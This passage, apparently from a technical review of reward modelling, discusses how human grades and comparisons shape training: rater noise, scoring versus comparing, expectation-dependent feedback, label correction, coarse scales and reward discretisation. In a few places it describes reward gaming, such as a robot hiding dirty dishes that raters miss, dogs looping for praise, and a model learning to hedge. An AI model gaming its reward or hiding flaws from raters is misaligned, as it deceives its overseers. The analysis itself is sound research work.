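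People also change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons between pairs of responses after three days, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. These are comparisons, so they don't show how stable a five-point grade for a single response would be.

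Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. If none of them opens the cupboards, they will all agree that a kitchen with dirty dishes hidden inside them is clean. Telling raters to concentrate on major errors may even turn noise into bias, because they will then all overlook minor errors that the designers may care about.

### Scoring against comparing

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) showed that people's scores don't necessarily contain more information than their comparisons. Two scores are enough to rank two items, but someone who scores the items separately may put them in a different order from someone who compares them directly.

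One hundred online workers did each of seven tasks, with each worker randomly assigned to a scoring or a comparing version. The scores were then converted into orderings, and the wrong orderings were counted.

| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
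| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those tasks the table shows how often workers disagreed. Comparing produced fewer errors on all seven tasks and took less time, though some of the time saved may be because one answer covers two items. The advantage was small on taglines and search results, the tasks most like grading an episode. It was largest on distances, where workers had to give a number for something they had probably never measured.

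Fewer errors per answer do not settle the matter, because a comparison conveys only one bit. Shah and colleagues therefore asked which format gives better estimates from the same number of answers. In their model, each of d items has a true quality. A score equals the quality plus random error with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison reports which of two qualities is higher, after adding random error with standard deviation σ_o to the difference. With n answers spread evenly over the items, the best method's worst-case squared error per item is

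scores: dσ_c²/n

comparisons: between 0.0008κ · dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) · dσ_o²/n

Here κ = Φ(2B/σ_o)(1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), where B limits how far a quality can lie from the average and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Once n is large, both errors shrink in proportion to d/n, so which format is better depends on how noisy the two kinds of answer are, and collecting more data does not change it.

The theorem gives the form of the trade-off but not a usable threshold. Since κ is at most 1/4, the factor 5/κ² is at least 80, so the bounds guarantee an advantage for comparisons only when σ_c is more than about nine times σ_o. They guarantee one for scores only when σ_c is less than about a seventieth of σ_o. Most real projects probably fall between these limits. The paper's practical advice is to try both formats on a few items with known answers and measure the noise.

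The same paper also estimated the true values in three tasks from the answers of five workers at a time. For distances, estimates from comparisons had about half the squared error of estimates from scores (0.17 against 0.33). For spelling mistakes, the errors were nearly equal (0.36 for comparisons and 0.35 for scores). Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

In a more recent test, the same people used both formats. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues recruited 15 experts on Chinese painting, five for each of three genres. Each expert graded 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition, and also compared them in pairs. The experts' rankings agreed better when they came from comparisons (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than from grades (0.697). Each expert made about 12 times as many comparisons as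 grades, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the numbers.

Comparisons alone can show that one painting is the best of 50, but not whether it deserves a 3 or a 5. Zhao and colleagues converted the comparisons into scores with two different statistical methods, using paintings whose grades the experts agreed on as fixed points. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.16 points, compared with 0.28 without the fixed points.

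Comparisons usually give a more consistent order than grades, but that does not guarantee a better reward model. Kreutzer and colleagues fitted one reward model to their students' standardised grades and another to their comparisons, then checked both against an automatic measure of translation errors. The rank correlation was −0.22 for the grade-based model and −0.13 for the comparison-based one (more negative is better). They then used each model to train a translation system that started at 27.0 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. The system reached 28.1 with the grade-based model and 27.8 with the comparison-based one.

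These differences are small, and to avoid overfitting, the researchers drew about four fifths of each reward model's training batches from 90,000 translations scored by a program rather than by people. Still, the result fits White and colleagues' objection that comparisons cannot show when both options are bad.

Metz and colleagues found in simulation that reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons both matched the true reward less well as noise increased, and both got worse by more than models trained on scores for whole groups of similar steps. But the researchers had set the noise in each format to a comparable level, so their test measures how much a given amount of noise affects the fitting, not which format people answer more reliably.

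For long episodes, the case for comparing is weaker than the times in the table suggest. A rater who compares two 20-minute runs has to watch both and remember the first while judging the second. The studies above used sentences, pictures and short sounds, which people can compare quickly.

### Grades that depend on what the rater expects

The raters discussed so far were trying to measure the item in front of them, but people who train an agent may be doing something else with their scores. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal by the shortest route that avoided certain squares. After each step, they moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and +50 (treats).

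The researchers had programmed all the dog's movements in advance. In the first two episodes it behaved badly, adequately or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third episode it behaved adequately for everyone, avoiding the forbidden squares but taking a detour. The first step of that episode was therefore identical in all three groups, but the feedback was not:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback for the same step | Median |
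|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Adequate | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The group that had seen bad behaviour differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Participants seem to have rewarded improvement and punished failure to improve, although individual responses varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points.

A reward function cannot reproduce this pattern, because it assigns one number to an action in a given state, and here one group praised and another punished the same action in the same state. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the *advantage*, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning, is a better model of such feedback. The advantage is the return expected after taking a particular action, minus the return expected from the agent's usual behaviour in that state.

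For the kitchen robot, suppose that leaving a dirty plate is worth 1, rinsing it is worth 3 and washing it is worth 5. A rater whose feedback follows the advantage would respond like this:

| What the robot usually does | Feedback for leaving | Feedback for rinsing | Feedback for washing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the plate | 0 | +2 | +4 |
| Rinses the plate | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Washes the plate | −4 | −2 | 0 |

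Old feedback becomes misleading as the robot improves. Suppose the robot usually leaves the plates early in training and earns +2 when it occasionally rinses one. Later it washes every plate, and the rater, who now expects this, gives 0. If the developers fit one reward model to all the feedback, the model will assign about 2 to rinsing and about 0 to washing. Training on that model takes the robot back to rinsing. MacGlashan and colleagues report a case of this kind of unlearning on a real robot trained with TAMER, Knox and Stone's early system, which fits a single function to all of a trainer's feedback.

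Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), avoids the problem by not fitting a reward function. It makes the recent action more probable after positive feedback and less probable after negative feedback, in proportion to the size of the feedback. If the feedback equals the advantage, this leads to a policy that small changes cannot improve. The researchers used COACH to train five behaviours on a small wheeled robot. However, each piece of feedback applies only to the policy the trainer was watching, so a person must watch the agent throughout training.

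Nobody in this experiment graded a whole episode on a fixed scale, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to grades of that kind. A rubric that ties each grade to the state of the room, like the one Lee and colleagues used for robots, leaves less room for raters' expectations to affect the grade than a slider between shocks and treats. The risk should be greatest when raters watch the agent improve over weeks and the developers pool all the grades. If raters grade old and new episodes in one session and in random order, their expectations should stay roughly constant, and subtracting a constant from every grade does no harm. Developers could check for drift by including some early episodes in later sessions and seeing whether their grades have changed.

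### Grades as messages to a learner

Even a trainer whose expectations stay constant may not intend feedback as a quantity to maximise. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) distinguished two ways of teaching in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. A parent who gives a child a sweet for using the toilet may want the child to seek more sweets, or to conclude that using the toilet was right. The two aims call for different patterns of feedback when a task has several steps.

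In their first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on single steps by 24 virtual dogs, which had to follow a path to a house without entering a garden. A dog that maximised only its total feedback could exploit most people's feedback by walking most of the way along the path, being praised for each correct step, then cutting back through the garden, being scolded, and starting again. On a scale from −1 to +1 per step, one such six-step loop earned an average total of +1.20. The feedback of 36 of the 39 participants rewarded at least one loop, even by their own judgement of which treats and scoldings a dog would accept.

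The participants followed two main strategies. Fifteen of them rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could earn praise just by walking back and forth.

The pattern weakened but persisted when people trained one dog over time. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 37 people trained a dog that seemed to improve over several days. Their rewards for correct steps shrank as the dog improved, which fits the idea that feedback depends on expectations. When the dog walked the loop on the last day, 24 of the 37 still gave it a positive total reward.

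A single grade for a whole episode does not create this kind of loop, because repeating the cycle raises the grade only if the rater likes it. The experiments still matter here because they cast doubt on treating a grade as an amount of value. A rater may give a 5 to mean "yes, do it like that" and a 2 to mean "you can do better". Regression treats these messages as quantities instead of using them to work out what the rater wanted.

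### Correcting noisy labels with a few clean ones

Developers can use a small number of trustworthy labels to estimate how often the ordinary ones are wrong. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for labels that only mark a single response as good or bad, such as a user's click on a "like" button. The method is based on the observation that labels are noisier for some responses than for others. People can easily judge a reply that ignores an explicit instruction, but they may reasonably disagree about one that offers sympathy instead of practical advice.

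For each response, CleanRM estimates two error rates. One, μ, is the probability that a good response gets the label "bad", and the other, ν, is the probability that a bad response gets the label "good". Let ℓ₁ be the reward model's ordinary loss if the label is "good", and ℓ₀ its loss if the label is "bad". CleanRM replaces them with corrected losses:

recorded as good: ((1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀) / (1 − μ − ν)

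recorded as bad: ((1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁) / (1 − μ − ν)

For a response with μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, the corrected loss is (0.9ℓ₁ − 0.2ℓ₀)/0.7 when the recorded label is "good" and (0.8ℓ₀ − 0.1ℓ₁)/0.7 when it is "bad". If the response is truly good, raters record "good" 80% of the time and "bad" 20% of the time. The average corrected loss is then exactly ℓ₁, the loss that a correct label would have given, so the errors in individual labels cancel out on average.

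A second small network estimates the error rates μ and ν from the response. CleanRM uses these estimates to infer the likely true labels from the noisy ones, and adjusts the network until the result resembles the clean data. It measures this resemblance with *optimal transport*, the smallest total change needed to turn one collection of data into another. The measure counts differences in both labels and content, so the method compares noisy labels with clean labels for similar responses.

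Pan and colleagues tested this on three data sets of language-model responses. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others at rates that varied between responses. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the original labels that the reward model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

| Data set | No correction | Best rival method | CleanRM |
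|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Correcting the labels clearly helped, but CleanRM beat the best rival by only a modest margin. It also had the lowest squared error on all three data sets, though several rivals had a lower average absolute error. When CleanRM used a single error rate for all responses instead of estimating separate rates, its R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.34 to 0.10. A language model trained with CleanRM scored 0.79 on the HarmBench safety test, compared with 0.67 without correction.

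The method assumes that the clean labels are right. If the experts who provide them share a bias with the ordinary raters, the reward model will learn that bias. The proof that errors cancel also assumes that the estimated error rates are correct. In the experiments, the "clean" labels were the data sets' original labels and the researchers generated the noise themselves, so the tests do not show how well the method handles real raters' mistakes.

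Applying the method to graded episodes would take further work. The researchers reduced the data sets' scores to two classes before testing. Two classes require two error rates for each response, but five grades require 20, because each true grade can be mistaken for any of the other four. The rates would also have to change over time if raters' expectations shifted as the agent improved.

CleanRM also requires μ + ν to be less than 1 for every response. As the sum approaches 1, the corrected losses become very large and training becomes unstable. The run with the dishes hidden in the cupboard violates this condition because every rater calls it good, so ν equals 1 and the denominator is zero or negative. An inspector who opened the cupboards could supply the right label, but the developers would have to replace the wrong grades, since no reweighting can recover the right label from them.

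## What do coarse scores leave out?

A five-point scale can lead training towards the wrong policy even if the rater inspects every run of the kitchen robot thoroughly, including inside the cupboards, and never makes a mistake. This is because each grade covers a range of quality, and the rater cannot record where in that range a run falls.

### A better policy with a lower average grade

Suppose the true quality of a run ranges from 0 to 100 and each grade covers an equal band, so that 0 to 20 is a 1, 20 to 40 is a 2, and so on. Policy A performs consistently, while policy B is usually slightly worse but sometimes excellent.

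| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of its runs | 61 every time | 59 in 70% of runs, 99 in 30% |
| Grades | 4 every time | 3 in 70% of runs, 5 in 30% |
| Mean grade | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Mean quality | 61 | 71 |

An algorithm that maximises the average grade chooses A, although B is 10 points better on average. Collecting more grades won't help, because every grade is already correct and the error comes from rounding. The middle of the band for a 4 is 70, so the grade overstates A's runs by 9 points. The middles of the bands for a 3 and a 5 are 50 and 90, so the grades understate each of B's runs by 9 points.

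With equal bands, treating a grade as the middle of its band misstates a run's score by at most half a band, so a policy whose average grade is more than one grade higher is better. A finer scale reduces the maximum error. With ten bands of 10 points each, A always gets a 7 and B averages 7.2, which ranks them correctly.

A less consistent rater would also have done better here, because a perfectly consistent one draws a sharp line between two runs that are almost equally good. If the rater's impression of each run were off by a random amount of up to 10 points either way, runs of quality 59 and 61 would both receive a mixture of 3s and 4s, averaging 3.45 and 3.55. B's overall average would then be about 3.9, ahead of A's 3.55.

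If nobody knows how wide the bands are, the one-grade limit no longer holds. Economists have the same problem with happiness surveys. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) warns against comparing average answers unless one group's answers *stochastically dominate* the other's. One policy's grades dominate another's if, for every grade, it has at least as large a share of its runs at or above that grade. Neither policy passes this test, since A has more runs at 4 or above and B has more at 5. Writing 7 instead of 5 for the top grade keeps the grades in order but raises B's average to 4.2, which reverses the result. Even a policy that passes the test may be worse if its runs fall near the bottom of their bands.

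Ordinal regression estimates the thresholds, but this does not fully solve the problem, because stretching the hidden scale and its thresholds together explains the same answers equally well. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) summarises a result by Bond and Lang, who showed that ranking two groups by average happiness requires either treating the answers as cardinal or assuming a particular shape for the distribution of hidden happiness. Ordinal regression does the latter when it assumes, for example, that the rater's errors are logistic.

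Some evidence suggests that people use a scale roughly as the example supposes. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), respondents rated their life satisfaction in whole numbers and then gave the exact value they would have chosen without that restriction. Most of the exact values were within half a point of the original answer, so people seem to treat a grade as a rounded number. But they gave both answers on the same scale, so the result can't show that each step represents the same amount of satisfaction.

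### The ceiling

Runs of quality 82 and 99 both receive a 5. This hardly matters early in training, because the robot rarely earns a 5, but later it can stop the robot from improving.

Developers commonly train a policy to maximise the average reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The ideal policy multiplies the starting policy's probability of each run by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Runs with equal rewards get the same multiplier, so their relative proportions don't change. Suppose the starting policy produces one excellent run for every nine that barely deserve a 5. If all ten get a reward of 5, the ideal policy keeps that ratio, however weak the penalty. In practice, a fitted reward model will give these runs slightly different rewards, but the grades provide no evidence that the differences are real.

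Raters can also only err in one direction at the top of the scale, by scoring a run too low. Suppose a rater scores one point too high 10% of the time and one point too low 10% of the time. A run that deserves a 3 still averages 3, but a run that deserves a 5 averages 4.9, because there is no 6 to balance the 4s. This puts runs that are hard to judge at a disadvantage. If all raters give a conventionally clean kitchen a 5, but 30% of them give a 4 to a better result reached in an unfamiliar way, the averages are 5.0 and 4.7, and training favours the conventional result.

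A learner can treat a score at the end of a scale as a lower bound. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) had people compare two robot paths by moving a slider towards the one they preferred. Without noise, the difference in reward is proportional to how far the slider moves, unless it reaches the end. Then the difference is at least the largest the slider can express. Ordinal regression treats a top grade similarly, since the highest category has no upper threshold, whereas ordinary regression takes a 5 to mean exactly 5. Wilde and colleagues also proved that, if the user makes no mistakes, the learner's worst-case error is never larger with slider answers than with plain choices between the same paths.

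Mistakes among the best runs do more damage than mistakes among the worst, as *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed for language models. This is because the multiplier exp(reward/β) grows very quickly with reward. Suppose the starting policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The trained policy then takes 63% of its outputs from the starting policy's top tenth and less than 1% from its bottom half. With an accurate reward model, the paper's formula gives an average true quality of 0.90. Reversing the model's ranking of the worst half barely changes that average, but reversing its ranking of the best half lowers it to 0.60. A ceiling on the scores ties the best outputs instead of reversing them, so it lowers the average less.

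Zhang and colleagues also measured how well scores separate good answers. They had the language model GPT-4.1 write a *rubric* for each prompt, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, and an answer's score was the weighted share of criteria it met. These scores agreed with GPT-4.1's own preferences in 66.2% of pairs of weaker answers, but only 40.3% of pairs of stronger ones. Agreement can fall below 50% because ties counted as errors. The stronger answers may also have been closer in quality, which would make them harder to separate by any method.

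To improve the rubrics, GPT-4.1 examined two high-scoring answers at a time and added criteria that distinguished them. For one medical question, it added a criterion that the answer mention the need for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. After four rounds, agreement on stronger answers rose to 49.2%. A model trained on the revised medical rubrics beat a reference model in 31.4% of comparisons, up from 21.7% with the original rubrics. The experiment shows that finer criteria helped training, but because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, it doesn't show that people would draw the same distinctions.

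Raters can also extend the scale during training, as the ranking method R4 allows. If a rater adds a 6 late in training, some of the episodes that earlier received a 5 may deserve a 6 too. Unless someone grades them again, those episodes will rank below new ones that are no better.

### What R4's theorem establishes

How much can error-free grades reveal in principle? The proof by Kharyal and colleagues that R4 excludes only reward functions that contradict the order of the grades gives an answer. It rests on three assumptions:

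1. The rater has a fixed reward function and grades without noise, and each grade covers a range of returns under that function.
2. The reward model is flexible enough to represent the rater's function exactly.
3. The soft ranks that R4 computes equal the ordinary ranks. (A second theorem allows a small error here.)

Let c(τ) be the grade of episode τ, and G(τ) its return under some candidate reward function. The candidate respects the order of the grades if

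c(τ) < c(τ′) implies G(τ) < G(τ′)

for every pair of graded episodes. Kharyal and colleagues call R4's set of solutions complete, because it leaves out no function that passes this test, and minimal, because no other loss could narrow it without further assumptions.

This is a good property in a loss, but it also shows that the grades only narrow the reward down to a set of functions, which can rank policies differently. Suppose the rater has graded a bad run, a neutral run and a good run. The table shows two reward functions that put the runs in this order, and the average return each gives to two policies.

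| | Bad run | Neutral run | Good run | Policy that is always neutral | Policy that is good half the time and bad half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Second function | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

R4's loss is zero for both functions, so the grades can't distinguish between them, even though the first ranks the steady policy higher and the second ranks the erratic one higher. More grades for the same three kinds of run would not resolve this. Regression on classes 0, 1 and 2 removes the ambiguity only by assuming that the classes are equally spaced, and it then rates the two policies as equally good.

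Varied episodes can narrow the set considerably, because a return is a sum of rewards. Suppose the rater gives a higher grade for scrubbing one pan than for washing three cups, and a still higher grade for washing four. If the rewards add up, the pan is worth between three and four cups. Many such orderings could fix the relative values of different actions quite closely. But the differences have to be large enough to change the grade, and a rater who looks only at the final state of the room may not be adding anything up.

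The second assumption is also hard to meet. If the rater opens the cupboards but the robot's recorded data don't show what is inside, no function of those data can match the rater's judgement. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that the true function is among the solutions.

### Asking how much better

Comparisons leave out more than grades do. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method can always find the best language model from comparisons alone. Their proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts, with each model giving the better answer to one of them. Two developers could agree about which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons would be identical, so any method would produce the same result for both, and that result would be wrong for one of them.

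In the paper's illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. Another model gives slightly better answers to two other prompts, improvements worth 0.2 each, and so wins two of the three comparisons. The theorem only rules out a method that succeeds for every possible preference, so it does not show how often existing methods choose badly.

Randomness in people's answers offers a partial way around the theorem. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that if one person made each comparison many times, with errors of the kind the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the frequencies would show how large the differences were. An answer that wins 60% of the time would be slightly better, and one that wins 95% of the time much better. Whitfill and Slocum object that people would almost always reject an answer with an obvious spelling mistake, and would reject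 one with dangerous medical advice about as often, although the medical advice matters far more. Real data sets also tend to contain just one comparison for each pair of answers.

Comparisons pooled from many people also leave out how strongly each person prefers one answer to another. If 60 people out of 100 prefer answer X to answer Y, all 100 may care equally, or the 40 who prefer Y may care ten times as much as the rest. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) concludes that comparisons cannot identify exactly which answer maximises welfare, although a policy learned from them may still come reasonably close.

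Grades reduce this problem, because a rater can give the dangerous answer a 1 and the clumsy one a 4. But on a five-point scale the largest difference is four grades and the smallest is one, so no recorded improvement can count for more than four times as much as another. In the medical example the true ratio is 500 to 1. If better wording raises an answer from 4 to 5, five such improvements outweigh correcting the medical error.

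Whitfill and Slocum also argue that ordinary rating scales are not cardinal, because a 5 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times as good as a 1. Their conclusion is reasonable, but ratios are the wrong test. They also prove that adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the preferred model unchanged, so only differences between grades matter. A better objection, and a familiar one, is that the steps between grades may not be equal in value.

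#### Willingness to pay

Their solution is to ask about money. A labeller sees two answers, chooses the better one, and states the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. If w is that amount, y′ the better answer and y the worse one, the reward model r has the loss

(r(y′) − r(y) − w)²

Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough judgements of how much better one answer is than another, maximising the average fitted reward always selects the best available model. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 of these judgements, and reported that stating an amount made each one take roughly 6–10% longer. On held-out pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted the labellers' stated amounts with 56% lower squared error than a model trained only on which answer was better.

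This result shows that the amounts contain a learnable signal, but not that they measure value. A model trained on stated amounts should predict them better than a model that has never seen any, even if the amounts don't measure value.

The proof assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the labeller. It also assumes that the stated amounts are accurate, although nobody paid them. Whitfill and Slocum cite research which found that hypothetical and real payments do not differ greatly. They divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, so a labeller who doubled every amount would not change the result, but one who exaggerated more about serious matters would distort the trade-offs the method is meant to capture. This division also treats all labellers as caring equally strongly overall, which may be false.

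Another weakness is that the labellers agreed only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples, and a single person judged each pair in the training data. Asking labellers how much money they would offer to remove an error doesn't help if they lack the knowledge to notice it, as can happen with a medical error.

The training results are encouraging but mixed. Whitfill and Slocum compared their approach with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the first test, labellers judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. The version that used stated amounts matched the labeller's preference in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for ordinary DPO. But the researchers had piloted several designs and expanded this one after it showed promise, so the difference may be overstated.

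In a full training run on the real judgements, the version using stated amounts produced the preferred answer in 51.6% of cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 51.1%. When the researchers weighted each case by the stated amount, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on cases where the answers differed mainly in style, with 66.7% against 55.6%. The method should produce this pattern, because it gives less weight to differences that labellers would pay little for.

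### Two absolute anchors

Coarse absolute judgements can supply information that comparisons lack. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a reward model that predicts two numbers for each response, an average value r and a standard deviation s, which represents disagreement between people. With normally distributed values, the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is

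Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding the same constant to every r leaves this probability unchanged, and so does multiplying every r and s by the same positive number. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the level or the scale of the values, however many people make.

An *anchor* is a fixed threshold of quality. Fang and colleagues add two of them, τ₁ and τ₂, and label each response according to whether it reaches each one. In effect, this is a rating scale with three grades, such as bad, normal and good. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that the response reaches the lower and upper thresholds, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the normal curve, then

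s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 40 and 70, and that 84% of people consider a response at least normal while 50% consider it good. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so r is 70 and s is about 30. If 98% had considered it at least normal instead of 84%, r would still be 70 but s would be only about 15. Three grades are enough to recover r and s because people disagree, and how much they disagree shows how far the average lies from each threshold.

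The result depends on the normal distribution and on thresholds that mean the same thing to everyone. It also solves a narrower problem than the one Whitfill and Slocum raise. Adding a constant to every value, or changing the scale, doesn't change which policy has the highest average. The anchors add an absolute level and a clearer separation between a response's quality and people's disagreement about it.

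The anchor labels in the experiments came from another reward model or from a language model acting as judge, not from people. For a three-billion-parameter model trained on the MultiPref data set, adding anchors raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 73% to between 78% and 82%. Some of this improvement may have come from the knowledge of the models that supplied the labels rather than from the anchors' mathematical role. The method still outperformed nearly all the alternatives with half as many anchor labels, which suggests that a project could collect absolute grades for only some of its responses.

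### The case for coarser rewards

These methods all try to obtain more detail, but Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) that reward models already provide too much. Their example is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several equally good answers. Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year.

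Such differences matter in training because common algorithms compare each answer's reward with a baseline, such as the average reward for other answers to the same prompt. An answer that scores slightly above the baseline becomes more likely even if it is no better than the rest. If the extra reward consistently goes with some feature, such as a cautious tone, the agent learns to produce that feature.

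Viswanathan and colleagues therefore measure two properties of a reward model r, ignoring differences smaller than a tolerance ε:

discriminative ability = the probability that r(a) > r(b) + ε when a is better than b

specificity = the probability that |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε when a and b are equally good

A reward model can order every good answer above every bad one and still have low specificity. Viswanathan and colleagues show this by assuming that true quality comes in whole-number classes, and that the model's output is the class plus an error of less than half a step in either direction. Two outputs count as tied if they differ by no more than a tolerance of ε steps. If all errors in that range are equally likely, discriminative ability for neighbouring classes is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε). With zero tolerance, the model orders the classes perfectly but never counts equally good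 answers as tied. With a larger tolerance, it identifies more ties but misses more real differences. The average of the two properties peaks at 5/6, when ε is 2/3. With only two classes, rounding the output at a threshold halfway between them makes both properties perfect.

#### Grouping similar rewards

A real reward model doesn't come with known thresholds, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate groups from its uncertainty. Their method has four steps:

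1. Run the reward model four times on each answer, randomly switching off 2% of its units each time, and use the variation in its outputs to estimate how uncertain it is.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, calculate the probability that their rewards differ by less than a set amount Δ.
3. Group the answers so that, within a group, this probability exceeds a chosen minimum for every pair.
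4. Replace each answer's reward with the rank of its group.

For Skywork V1, Δ was 10 and the minimum probability was 80%. If each reward has a standard deviation of 2, rewards of 2 and 5 have a 99% chance of differing by less than 10, so the two answers can share a group. The chance is only 24% for rewards of 2 and 14, which is too low for those answers to be grouped together.

On a set of prompts with several correct answers, the method raised specificity for all four reward models tested, at some cost in discriminative ability:

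| Reward model | Discriminative ability, original | Discriminative ability, grouped | Specificity, original | Specificity, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

Viswanathan and colleagues describe the drop in performance as modest, which is fair for the two Skywork models but not for GRM. GRM fell from 83.3% to 35.3% on the benchmark's own accuracy measure, which requires every correct answer to score above every incorrect one.

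#### Training on grouped rewards

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Viswanathan and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed reward model. In its training data, 80% of the answer pairs favoured following instructions correctly and 20% favoured hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". A language model trained on the original rewards at first followed instructions better, then got worse as its answers filled up with hedging. A model trained on grouped rewards hedged less and kept its performance on the main task. Asked a riddle, it settled on the answer "casino", while the other model kept adding "possibly" to its explanation.

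They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, with the four ordinary reward models. Using two strengths of KL penalty and three benchmarks made 24 comparisons, with three runs each. Grouping clearly improved results in 10 comparisons, and Viswanathan and colleagues count the other 14 as ties.

Grouping had mixed effects on mathematics scores. Before training, the model scored 47.2 on the MATH benchmark. With ArmoRM and the stronger penalty, training on the original rewards cut this to 20.8, while grouping kept it at 45.1. Here grouping prevented a collapse but did not improve on the starting model. With Skywork V2 and the same penalty, the average was 51.6 on the original rewards but 33.4 with grouping, because one grouped run failed. The comparison counts as a tie only because that failure made the results vary so widely.

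### When rounding loses information and when it removes false detail

*Chasing the Tail* finds that training needs to distinguish excellent answers from very good ones, whereas *Discretizing Reward Models* finds that distinguishing among good answers encourages exploitation of the reward model. The findings are compatible because the effect of these distinctions depends on whether they reflect real differences in quality. One correct solution to a mathematics problem is often as good as any other, so a reward model that prefers one is probably responding to style. Two correct medical answers, however, can differ in a way that matters to the patient. The theory in *Discretizing Reward Models* assumes that quality comes in separate classes, and the training benchmarks mostly test whether an answer is right or follows instructions, so both favour rounding the scores.

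Coarse scores lose information when quality varies within a grade. This matters most once the agent earns mostly top grades, or when policies differ in how consistent they are. But coarse scores also remove false detail when the differences within a grade are smaller than the reward model's own errors. For example, NVIDIA's robot reward model is wrong by 0.40 of a grade on average, so scores of 4.4 and 4.6 for two runs are weak evidence that the second is better.

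The placement of the boundaries between scores also matters. The five-point scale separates policy A's runs at 61 from policy B's at 59. Grouping runs by similarity would put 59 and 61 together and 99 in its own group, so it would correctly favour B. But ranking the groups discards the distances between them. If three groups have true qualities of 10, 20 and 99, their ranks are 0, 1 and 2. A policy that always achieves 20 then has the same average rank as one that achieves 10 and 99 equally often, although the second policy's average quality is much higher, at 54.5.

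If the scale is too coarse for raters to record a distinction, developers can't recover it from the grades later. They can round a reward model's output at any time, though, and undo the rounding if it hurts training. This favours giving raters as fine a scale as they can use consistently, and rounding the output afterwards if its small differences turn out to mean nothing.

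## How is one score for a whole episode divided among its steps?

When a rater gives the kitchen robot's run a 4, the grade does not show which of the robot's actions led to it. Training changes the probability of individual actions, so developers need a way to divide the grade among the steps. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem.

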